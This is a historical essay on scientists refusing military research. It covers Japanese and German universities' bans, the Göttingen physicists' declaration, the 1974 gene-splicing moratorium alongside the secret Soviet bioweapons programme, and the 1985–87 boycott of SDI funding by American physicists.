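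Better evidence comes from 2017, when the fund's budget rose from ¥600 million to ¥11 billion and applications from institutes and companies nearly quadrupled. If university applications had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 90 of them instead of 22. Some of the gap may be because the new money also paid for very large projects, which suit companies better than small university research groups. But that hardly explains why universities then submitted no more than 12 proposals a year until 2022, while other applicants submitted between 61 and 111.

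The norm therefore seems to have kept universities away for about six years. It affected the ministry much less, which had a budget of around ¥10 billion a year and many other applicants. Companies and public institutes took the universities' place. The ministry may have lost some good ideas that only a university laboratory would have had, but nobody has shown that a line of military research stopped because universities did not take part.

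### The universities return

By 2026 universities again accounted for 52% of applications, the same share as in the round before the statement. The ministry accepted 47 projects, 30 of them from universities. About one university proposal in ten succeeded, compared with one in sixteen from other applicants. The Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, which opposes the fund, counts 19 universities among the winners in its editorial *主張/軍民両用研究/研究者を欺く軍事動員やめよ* (2026). Koizumi welcomed the figures as proof that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed.

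Shinshu University, in central Japan, used to forbid its staff to apply, on the grounds that the military might use their results. Its leadership reversed the policy in November 2025, and a year later the university had three accepted projects, one of them on storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. The local daily 信濃毎日新聞 complains in *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026) that the university has not explained how it vets proposals and did not engage with the teachers and students who objected. Nagoya University takes a middle course. Anyone there who wants to join a proposal, as leader or partner, must contact the research-security office about three weeks ahead, according to 名古屋大学's *令和8年度安全保障技術研究推進制度(委託・補助)* (2026). This gives the university a chance to step in, but restricts researchers far less than Shinshu's old ban did.

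The most common explanation is money. The government has cut its grants to national universities since turning them into corporations in 2004, which the Shinano newspaper likens to starving out a besieged town. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) also cites financial pressure, along with a more dangerous world. Japanese academics fully have four of the five freedoms a refuser may need, but their freedom to find other funding is weak.

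Two smaller causes probably contributed. The ministry added medicine to its research themes in 2026, including the treatment of wounds and post-traumatic stress, and a doctor may feel no moral conflict in applying for such a grant. The Council had also softened its position. Misato Matsuoka, a Japanese academic, dates its more balanced view of dual-use technology to 2022 (*South China Morning Post*, quoted in Мулько, 2026, *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*). University applications doubled in the next round.

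Japan's Defense Ministry wants to expand its cooperation with universities and companies. In November 2026 it announced plans to pay out its research funding mainly as grants, according to 凤凰网's *日本防卫省拟改革科研体制 扩大与大学及民间企业合作* (2026). Until now it has also commissioned research under contract. A grant usually leaves the recipient in charge of the project, so the change would somewhat weaken the Council's complaint about officials.

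### Six missing members and a new law

In October 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six of the 105 scholars the Council had nominated as members. No prime minister had done this before, and Suga never gave a specific reason. All six worked in the humanities, law or social sciences, and several had criticised the government's security laws. The Shinano newspaper traces the government's pressure on the Council to the 2017 statement. This is an inference, but a plausible one, because ruling-party politicians attacked the Council's stand on military research as soon as the dispute broke out. The six kept their university posts and continued to criticise the government.

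In June 2025 parliament passed a law that took the Council out of the state and made it a special corporation. The law lets the Council choose its own members, so a prime minister can no longer reject nominees as Suga did. But the prime minister appoints the auditors who inspect the Council's work and the committee that evaluates it. Supporters argued that an academy outside the government would be more independent, as in other rich countries, while opponents thought the law created new ways to interfere.

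The new Council first met on 1 October 2026 and elected as president Kazuto Kato, an emeritus professor at Osaka University who had promised to protect the Council's independence, as しんぶん赤旗's *学術会議が法人に/新会長「学術の独立性守る」* (2026) reports. The law did not repeal the three statements, which had never had legal force. According to the Shinano editorial, the reorganisation left universities less able to resist and so encouraged them to apply. The dates only partly support this, because university applications had already reached 123 when the 2025 call closed, three weeks before the law passed, although rectors could by then see the direction of government policy.

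### The Göttingen Eighteen

West German physicists made a narrower promise than the Japanese. In early April 1957 the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a further development of artillery. On 12 April eighteen nuclear physicists responded with a public declaration. Four of them, Max Born, Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue, had won Nobel Prizes. Six were among the ten German scientists whom the British had interned in 1945 to find out how far Hitler's bomb project had got.

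The eighteen explained that a single tactical bomb could cause as much destruction as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for the moment, but did not trust it to do so forever. They thought a small country like theirs would protect itself best by giving up all nuclear weapons. None of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons, but they were keen to continue working on civilian nuclear power.

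Adenauer at first replied that the physicists lacked the knowledge to judge the matter. Five days after the declaration, he met with five of them in Bonn. In a joint statement from the meeting, they said that West Germany would make no nuclear weapons of its own, so the government had no reason to ask nuclear physicists to help develop any.

Adenauer gave up very little by making the concession. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. Adenauer wanted the army to have launchers for American warheads, which required trained soldiers but no German physicists. His party and its Bavarian ally won an absolute majority in September 1957, and parliament voted for the launchers in March 1958. Nobody was offering the eighteen physicists the work they had refused. The closest thing to an offer was a secret plan of 1957 and 1958 to develop nuclear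 weapons with France and Italy, which Charles de Gaulle ended for his own reasons.

The declaration had more effect as advice and example. It helped start a mass movement against nuclear arms. The eighteen signatories also kept their chairs and institutes, which showed younger scientists that a West German professor could publicly defy the chancellor and face no more than a rebuke.

### Civil clauses

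Some German universities have adopted a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), which limits their research, and often their teaching, to peaceful or civilian ends. The University of Bremen's academic senate adopted an early one in 1986, and many other universities followed after 2010, often at the urging of students. Campaigners count about 70 universities and colleges with such a clause, out of more than 400 in the country.

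German universities word their restrictions differently. The Bremen senate rejected any participation in research with a military use or aim, and called on members of the university to decline topics and funding that could serve armament. Since 2010, Tübingen's policy has been that teaching and research "should" serve peaceful purposes. The Technical University of Darmstadt committed itself in 2012 to exclusively peaceful goals and added that its research should have a civilian use. The difference between "peaceful" and "civilian" matters in practice because an engineer who works on air defence for Ukraine can argue in good faith that the work serves peace, but can hardly call it civilian.

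When the state merged the university in Karlsruhe with a national research centre in 2009, only the centre had a civil clause. Students voted to extend the clause to the whole institute, but the state parliament kept it only for the former research centre. Professors' freedom to take military money therefore depended on which part of the institute employed them.

The clauses are loosely enforced nearly everywhere. In most places researchers judge their own projects, and an ethics committee reviews only the doubtful ones and can do little more than advise. Few clauses name a penalty. In 2013 reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that the Pentagon had paid German universities and research institutes more than $10 million since 2000, which surprised many people there. Universities also rarely publish what they have turned down, so Germany has no figures comparable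 to Japan's, and it is unclear whether the clauses have stopped many projects during informal discussions or hardly any.

### Bavaria forbids them

State parliaments make university law in Germany, and they differ on whether universities must commit to peaceful research. Bremen requires its universities to have a civil clause. North Rhine-Westphalia added a commitment to peace to its university law in 2014, but a new government removed it in 2019, leaving each university to decide for itself.

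Bavaria went much further in July 2024, when its parliament passed a law to promote the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. The law bars universities from restricting research to civilian use and allows the Bundeswehr and the armed forces of Germany's NATO allies to use the results. Under the law, universities should cooperate with the Bundeswehr, and must do so when the state government finds it necessary for national security. Few if any Bavarian universities had a civil clause, so the law's main effect was to prevent future ones.

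In early 2025 the Bavarian branch of the education union GEW, together with peace groups and individual citizens, challenged the law in the state's constitutional court. They used a procedure that lets anyone in Bavaria challenge a law, even if it hasn't personally affected them. They mainly argued that the constitution's guarantee of academic freedom includes a university's right to set its own limits. The Bavarian government also appeals to academic freedom, on behalf of professors who want to do defence research but whose colleagues would vote to stop it.

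Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had changed the political debate over military research well before the Bavarian vote. The expert commission that advises the federal government on research called for closer links between civilian and military work, and in a 2024 paper on research security, the federal research ministry questioned the clauses. Defenders of the clauses answer that Germany can rearm without its civilian universities, since it has arms companies, two universities run by the Bundeswehr, and several institutes that work for the defence ministry within the Fraunhofer Society, a large applied-research organisation.

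### What a rule does for the individual

The case for the clauses is also weaker if companies and institutes can do the work just as well, because a university's refusal then doesn't prevent any weapon from being developed. Defenders would have to argue that the clauses are worth having for the sake of the people inside the university.

There are good reasons for these bans. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2019 said they would avoid working on an autonomous weapon but would not threaten to resign over it, and a rule helps people in that position. A doctoral student whose supervisor is tempted by a defence grant can point to the university's statutes without accusing anyone or finding out how many others feel the same way. A foreign student who could never get a security clearance keeps access to the laboratory. Japanese and German universities also have a history of scientists serving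 a criminal war one project at a time, often without a clear moment to refuse, and a rule made in calm years provides that moment.

The bans bind colleagues who disagree with them. A physicist who thinks that Taiwan or Ukraine shows the need for better defences is also following their conscience, but a majority vote in the senate overrides it. Universities could protect reluctant researchers and still let others do military work, for instance by guaranteeing that no one has to work on a military project and that nobody's degree or contract depends on it. Neither the Japanese Council nor most German universities chose this weaker rule. It would probably survive a change of government better, because the armed forces would lose only unwilling staff.

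A legislature or a funder can lawfully end a university's ban on military research. The Bavarian parliament voted to remove such bans. In Japan, the ministry offered money to universities that were short of it, and they lifted their own bans. Nobody was imprisoned or lost a passport. Unlike Kapitsa, a professor at Shinshu or in Munich can still decline military work and keep the job, but no longer works at an institution that also declines it. Opponents of these changes can go to court, protest, or vote for a parliament that will restore the bans, options that Soviet scientists did not have.

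### Whether the rules cover AI

The Japanese statements and the German clauses apply to every field, including AI in principle, but in practice they use different tests. Japanese universities have mostly looked at who funds the research, which is easy to establish. However, a laboratory that declined the defence ministry's money could still develop the same image-recognition method with a civilian grant and publish it, and the army could read the paper. The test under a German clause is the purpose of the research, which is closer to the moral question but very hard to determine for a general-purpose method.

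The draft list of research themes for 2026 from Japan's defense ministry (防衛省), *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマ案*, has 23 themes, with AI first and the control of several drones at once fourth. The final call from the ministry's acquisition agency (防衛装備庁), *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマについて*, is for basic research and excludes projects that only apply existing technology. An applicant's work can therefore be several steps away from any weapon. However, the exhibits at the ministry's technology symposium in November 2026 included AI-controlled drones. The published totals don't include a count of how many of the 291 university proposals concerned AI.

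The best-known test of a civil clause in Germany came at Tübingen. In late 2018, students occupied a lecture hall to protest Cyber Valley, an AI research alliance between universities, the Max Planck Society and companies including Amazon. They feared, among other things, that the military would use the results. The university had adopted its civil clause eight years earlier, but the alliance went ahead because its stated purposes were civilian. The students had no collaboration to withdraw, unlike the foreign professors who threatened to boycott KAIST.

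Much of Germany's military AI comes from outside the universities. Helsing, a company founded in 2021, develops AI for combat aircraft and builds attack drones, some of which it has supplied to Ukraine. It can hire graduates of Bremen or Tübingen, since their university's clause no longer applies to them.

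## The 1974 pause on gene splicing and the secret Soviet weapons programme

The university rules in Japan and Germany concern military research, and most have no end date. In July 1974 eleven American biologists who feared an accident made a much narrower request, asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of gene-splicing experiment until an international meeting had discussed the risks. Scientists who worked in the open observed the moratorium. Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme around the same technique, with the help of some of its leading molecular biologists.

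### Cutting and joining DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. By 1973 the method worked roughly like this:

1. An enzyme cuts the DNA of, say, a frog wherever a certain short sequence occurs, leaving "sticky" ends.
2. The same enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium.
3. The matching ends stick together, so the frog fragment becomes part of the ring.
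4. A bacterium takes up the ring and passes copies to its descendants. If it divides every 20 minutes, it has about a billion of them after ten hours.

Biologists could now study almost any gene in bulk. Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that engineered microbes have since been used to make insulin and many other drugs. But the biologists usually used *E. coli*, and some strains of it live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

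In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg that June to object. After consulting other colleagues, Berg postponed the experiment in the autumn. Nobody knew how large the danger was. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with the same virus, without any visible change in cancer rates. But according to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, many of the newcomers to the field were biochemists who had never learned how to avoid infecting themselves. Researchers still transferred cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with a cotton plug to protect the mouth.

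Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists who asked for plasmids after Berg's decision were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California told a conference how easily the new enzyme joined DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked for Berg's help.

### The Berg letter

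Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method with Boyer, was not invited and worried that the group would restrict his field in particular. He threatened to write his own letter, and Berg asked him to sign the group's letter instead. Boyer signed too, so the signatories included the two scientists best equipped to continue the work despite the letter.

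In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

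The signers asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, which allowed much of the field to continue. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists might have to postpone or even abandon worthwhile work. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider writing guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. The letter combined a moratorium with a short refusal pledge, since the signers gave up the experiments themselves before asking anyone else to.

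Some scientists went further than the letter required. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop experiments he had already begun and argued for tighter limits. That summer, the French state research agency imposed a similar pause through its grant reviews. Others resented the letter. *Nature* accidentally dropped a word when printing it, so the published version seemed to ban the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson's long-standing research. Anderson complained that the Americans could have written "less pompously".

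Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for an AI research institute. But the letter set up no inspections and no register of experiments, so the claim rests mainly on the absence of known violations. That absence is fairly good evidence that university laboratories complied. As Fredrickson explains, biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing the full evidence for others to check, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the violation. It is very weak evidence for military laboratories, because they have no need to publish.

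### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen the roughly 150 participants, of whom about 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they would file no stories until the meeting ended.

The scientists disagreed from the start. On the second day James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and a signer of the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, demanded to know what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, suggested solving the problem by using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence, liability and workers' compensation. In Fredrickson's account, this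 frightened the scientists into uniting, because it showed them who would write the rules if they didn't.

The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. In the morning Brenner proposed a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and nearly everyone agreed. Just before lunch, four or five people voted against the full statement, which contained the rules that replaced the pause. They included Watson and Cohen, two of the eleven who had called for the pause. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Anderson voted in favour, but only because he had not had time to consider all the issues.

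The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological protection. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Congress, the states and several towns considered their own laws, but Congress passed no bill to control the research nationally.

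The moratorium therefore did bind. It stopped some experiments for about seven months and led to rules that restricted the work for several years.

### Why the pause held

The moratorium's great advantage was that biologists did not decide independently whether to observe it. The leading molecular biologists knew one another, met at the same conferences and wanted to publish in the same few journals. The signers included people who would review everyone else's papers and grant applications. Individual conscience can hardly explain such complete observance. A pact among laboratories that each decide independently is fragile, as Leo Szilard found in 1939 when he asked physicists to withhold their fission results.

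Funding also helped the moratorium. The NIH, which favoured caution, paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and for some European laboratories, and Grace counts funders' cooperation among the things that mattered. American biologists could organise, object, resign and travel freely, but one who wanted to defy the NIH would have struggled to find another funder. In Japan, by contrast, dependence on a single source of money gradually wore down the universities' refusal of military research.

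Waiting also did laboratories little harm. Each lost a few months on two types of experiment, its competitors lost the same months, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon discuss how to resume. Szilard's physicists had no such date, and a single paper was enough to reveal their secret, whereas a paper that broke the 1974 pause would only have shown that its author had cheated.

Commercial interests had not yet taken hold either, but a few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly sought a patent on the technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out at the time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

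### Soviet biologists and the army's money

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons but does not provide for inspections. It came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference.

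The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since the late 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a far larger one, based on genetic engineering, to between 1969 and 1971. The leadership thus decided while the treaty was still under negotiation, and put the decision into effect as the country signed.

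Soviet biologists had their own reasons for wanting the programme. Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and by the mid-1950s the field was almost completely destroyed, according to *In the Front Line of World Science*. A decade later it was still far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious protein chemist, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970 and soon after one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. He reportedly wrote to the Party leadership that the country needed the new biotechnology for its defence. He reportedly also said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

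Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal. The government's documents remain secret, and Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described the letter, had only heard about it from friends. But most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political support. Several thought he had no personal interest in weapons and saw the programme as a way to gain power and direct money to scientists he favoured. A later director of his institute has publicly praised him for persuading the Party, though the director called the subject "biosecurity". Ovchinnikov gave the generals a scientific case for using genetic engineering in weapons. But the final decision lay with the military's General Staff, which had its own advocate of biological weapons, so the generals might have built something similar without him.

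Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian enterprise. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, Alibek (1999) told a committee of the US Congress that, as Biopreparat's first deputy director, he had been responsible for some 32,000 employees at 40 sites, more than half of the whole programme.

### Five delegates from Moscow

Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar. Alexander Bayev, Vladimir Engelhardt and Andrei Mirzabekov worked at the Academy's Institute of Molecular Biology, which Engelhardt had founded. Mikhail Kolosov and Yuri Berlin came from the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, which Ovchinnikov directed.

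Bayev, whom the National Library of Medicine identifies as the head of the delegation, had spent most of the years from 1937 to 1954 in Stalin's camps and in exile. In the conference's closing minutes, he said that the scientific community could be united even in a politically divided world, and that the Soviet delegates agreed with the consensus. Fredrickson thought he sounded somewhat wistful about the state of molecular biology in the Soviet Union.

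Cobb, a historian of genetics, writes that the "affable" Soviet delegates were involved in the weapons programme, but he does not say what any of them did. The evidence is strongest for Kolosov and Berlin, who worked at the Shemyakin Institute. According to the later director, three secret decrees named the institute among the main organisations that were to carry out the programme, the first in 1973, two years before the two men flew to California. Even so, a chemist at such an institute could have worked entirely on civilian projects, and the programme's secrecy kept many employees from learning what their colleagues did. For the other three delegates, the main evidence is Cobb's general statement, which does not establish what each man knew when Bayev made his speech.

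American scientists could not have found out about the Soviet programme by asking. In October 1986, a year after the third decree, an American delegation met Soviet colleagues at the Shemyakin Institute to discuss the control of biological weapons. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had also voted against the Asilomar statement, led the delegation.

### Whether the pause failed abroad

The moratorium concerned accidents, so it doesn't clearly support the objection that scientists' promises restrain only free countries, although American biologists did hold back while the Soviet Union armed itself. Grace reports that the organisers explicitly excluded military uses from the conference. Cobb attributes this to the recent treaty, which had apparently dealt with them, and Peterson notes that fears of biological weapons had been easing as the two superpowers negotiated. The historian Susan Wright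 takes a harsher view in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*. She thinks the conference was meant to support a decision for voluntary controls under the NIH, so Berg and the other organisers had to keep out the most fundamental questions, including military ones.

The Soviet programme broke the treaty, which makes no exception for work done safely. It may also have broken the moratorium by carrying out one of the deferred experiments between July 1974 and February 1975, but only records that are still secret could show whether it did. The safety rules that followed would not have hindered the programme, because a weapons laboratory can have airlocks, showers and excellent safety habits.

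American restraint also did not give the Soviet Union an advantage in weapons. Moscow had made its decision about three years before the Berg letter, and the United States no longer had an offensive programme for a pause to slow.

The moratorium arguably could not have reached a secret programme even if its organisers had put weapons on the agenda. Western biologists complied because they shared journals and funders and needed to publish, pressures that did not apply to Soviet weapons scientists. The Soviet delegates would probably have condemned biological weapons, as their government did in public, or Moscow would have kept them at home. Biologists who have called for pauses since 2012, for instance on flu virus research, have faced the same limit.

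### What an objector could have done

A Soviet biologist who objected to the weapons programme could not safely organise, because sounding out colleagues meant discussing a state secret. Protesting publicly would have revealed that secret, a far more serious offence than the essay for which Andrei Sakharov had lost his access to classified work. Resigning was possible in principle, but the Party also controlled appointments to other jobs. Zilinskas describes how the regional Party committee had to approve the head of a laboratory, and a local committee had to approve even an institute's librarian. As in Kapitsa's time, travel abroad required official permission and the state was the only funder.

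Older scientists also remembered worse treatment in the late 1930s, when the secret police arrested many microbiologists and put some of them to work in prison laboratories. After their release, some willingly kept working at the same institutions.

That left quiet refusal. Nobody knows how many biologists chose it, since those who made a successful excuse left no record of their real reason. Refusing would have meant giving up the equipment and money the programme offered at a time when civilian biology had little of either. Pasechnik, for example, received his own institute in Leningrad.

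Many of those who stayed had reason to think the work was justified. Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed former employees of secret laboratories, all of whom had to attend KGB briefings where they heard that the United States was still developing biological weapons, though some found the briefings crude. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The US government had also encouraged the suspicion in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Senior KGB officers probably knew that the real American programme had ended, but they had little reason to tell the staff.

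"I was a strong supporter of this program," Kenneth Alibek said in PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* (2003). He said he had regarded hiding it from British and American inspectors as his duty. His account is more believable than a claim of secret misgivings would be, because it does him no credit. But it is the testimony of one man who rose almost to the top, and junior staff may have felt differently.

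In 1989, during an official trip to France, Pasechnik became the first person from the programme to defect. A Soviet weapons scientist could speak out only by leaving the country, so voice, in Hirschman's terms, required exit. British and American intelligence officers questioned Pasechnik at length, and his information allowed their governments to press Moscow over a programme they had understood poorly. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had violated the convention and ordered the offensive work to stop. Zilinskas believes that parts of that work continue.

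Alibek visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found no sign of the programme he had spent his career trying to match. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and defected in 1992.

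## The boycott of American missile-defence research, 1985–1987

Thousands of physicists in the United States publicly refused to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), whereas Soviet biologists who objected to weapons work could refuse it only in silence. President Ronald Reagan had launched SDI with a speech in March 1983. The programme, which critics called Star Wars, paid for research into lasers, interceptor rockets and other weapons that might destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight.

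### A promise about money

In the spring of 1985, SDI's office for basic research began recruiting at universities. It soon received some 3,000 inquiries from scientists, and an official briefing paper called the response "immediate and overwhelming". Scientists who thought the programme foolish did not want Congress to count them among its supporters. That May, postdoctoral researcher David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund began a petition campaign at Cornell University, according to Physics Today. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started a similar petition, and the two efforts later merged.

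Signatories of the pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society, promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that anyone who took the money would lend a university's name to a dubious programme when its managers wanted prestigious names to show Congress. They hoped to persuade Congress and the public to stop supporting SDI, so the pledge relied on advice and shame at least as much as on withdrawing labour.

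The promise concerned the source of the money, so signers could easily tell whether they were keeping it. Signers of the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons have to work out what counts as supporting a weapon. But the SDI pledge still allowed a physicist to study a laser with a Navy grant, even if the results were as useful to missile defence as SDI-funded work.

Many signers objected on technical grounds. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, told Physics Today that physicists felt the idea of a foolproof defence insulted their scientific judgement more than their morals. This probably made signatures easier to collect, but it is a narrow basis for refusing military research in general. In the 1988 *Science and the Military* issue of Science for the People, a magazine opposed to military research, a Cornell professor of mechanics pointed out that lots of weapons do work, "which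 is all the more reason not to work on them". According to *Discursive Choices*, a later study of the boycott, the scientists chose language that challenged military research on campus while staying in line with existing institutions.

### The signers and the other physicists

By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physicists on the Illinois faculty had signed the pledge. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported the following month that it had reached more than 40 campuses and that a third of Harvard's physicists had joined. At Princeton, 75% of the physics faculty signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*.

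On 13 May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* put the total at nearly 7,000 by October, including nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked departments. In early 1988 it was still just above 7,000. Almost everyone who was going to sign had done so within a year. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge among physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), saw little value in pressing the rest.

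To learn what other physicists thought, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of SDI, paid for a survey in which a polling firm telephoned 549 of them, picked at random from the American Physical Society's membership list. Of these, 54% thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Their answers depended heavily on how far the programme would go:

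| Stage of SDI | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing | 43% | 49% |
| Deployment | 23% | 62% |

Of the physicists, 54% thought the programme a wrong step and 77% favoured basic research on it, so at least 31% held both views. The pledge asked this group to refuse SDI grants even for basic research they could have done with a clear conscience. More of the physicists approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine and the Stealth bomber, so most were not objecting to weapons in general. AI researchers made a similar distinction in 2019 between autonomous weapons and military logistics.

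A less careful poll gave a much more one-sided result. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States, telling them at the outset that he considered SDI "doomed to failure". Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it. Academy members may have been more hostile to SDI than other physicists, but Shurcliff's letter also gave supporters little reason to reply.

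### Why the programme did not run short of scientists

Simon Worden, an Air Force officer who assisted the programme's director, said in 1986 that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering community had signed the pledge and that very little SDI work was basic research. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but the budget figures support his view. According to Science for the People, SDI's payments to universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, in 1982 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, the 1986 figure is about 5% of the $3.1 billion Congress approved for the programme that year. If the people doing 60% of this university work had refused and nobody had replaced them, SDI would have lost about 3% of its work.

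Replacements were also plentiful. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* reported that academics had submitted close to 2,000 applications by August 1985. Cornell's director of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty there had shown some interest in SDI contracts. James Ionson, who ran the university office, had orders to recruit the country's most brilliant minds. When many of them refused, he reportedly said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". This may be true of routine measurements but hardly of inventing a new kind of laser, so the programme may have lost some quality that the budget figures do not show.

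Many signers probably gave up nothing by making the promise, because they worked in fields that SDI had no plans to fund. Others made sacrifices. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, had spent 20 years on optical computing when the military took a strong interest in it. He switched to medical imaging and gave up both Air Force and SDI funding.

Most SDI work took place in companies and government laboratories, where the pledge made little sense. Staff there seldom applied for grants, so promising not to seek SDI money meant little, and promising not to do the work amounted to resigning. Pierre Hohenberg of AT&T's Bell Laboratories and 13 other scientists therefore circulated an open letter in March 1986 asking Congress to limit SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research" (Anderson, Backus and colleagues, 1986). They also assured colleagues that they would try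 to stop anyone from attributing to the signers views that the letter did not state. The letter committed signers to no action, so they could object and keep their jobs. More than 1,600 people, many of whom worked on SDI, had signed by 19 June, and the total later passed 2,100.

A few insiders did leave their posts. David Parnas, a computer scientist at a Canadian university, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Richard Ruquist left a defence contractor in 1987, after 27 years of defence research. Roy Woodruff still supported the research, but he gave up a senior post at the Livermore weapons laboratory because he thought the physicist Edward Teller and a colleague had exaggerated X-ray laser results to the country's leaders. He said the laboratory then downgraded him to an entry-level position.

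### Officials who threatened to withhold money

American professors were free to organise, object, resign and travel, but finding non-military funding was harder. Robert Park of the American Physical Society said in 1986 that the Pentagon controlled 73% of federal spending on research and development. Graduating physicists increasingly complained that they could not find jobs outside defence, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*.

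At his confirmation hearing in July 1985 to head defence research, Donald Hicks told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who were outspoken in rejecting the Pentagon's aims, even for basic research. In an interview the following spring, he said that professors were free to make statements, but added, "I'm also free not to give the money". The Pentagon said he had been speaking hypothetically, although his immediate superior reportedly agreed with him.

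At the University of Illinois, the director of an Army engineering laboratory ordered an end to all projects with people who distanced themselves from SDI. He withdrew the order after heavy public criticism, but other researchers may have kept quiet to protect a grant, and they would have had no reason to say so afterwards.

### The argument over academic freedom

Jack Ruina opposed the boycott, although he had argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in 1964 and was deeply concerned about SDI's goals. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987), he warned against pressing colleagues to refuse a sponsor for political reasons. Academics depend on one another's judgement for publications, grants and promotion. If colleagues also judge which causes are just, a young physicist may turn down SDI money to please the people who will decide on tenure.

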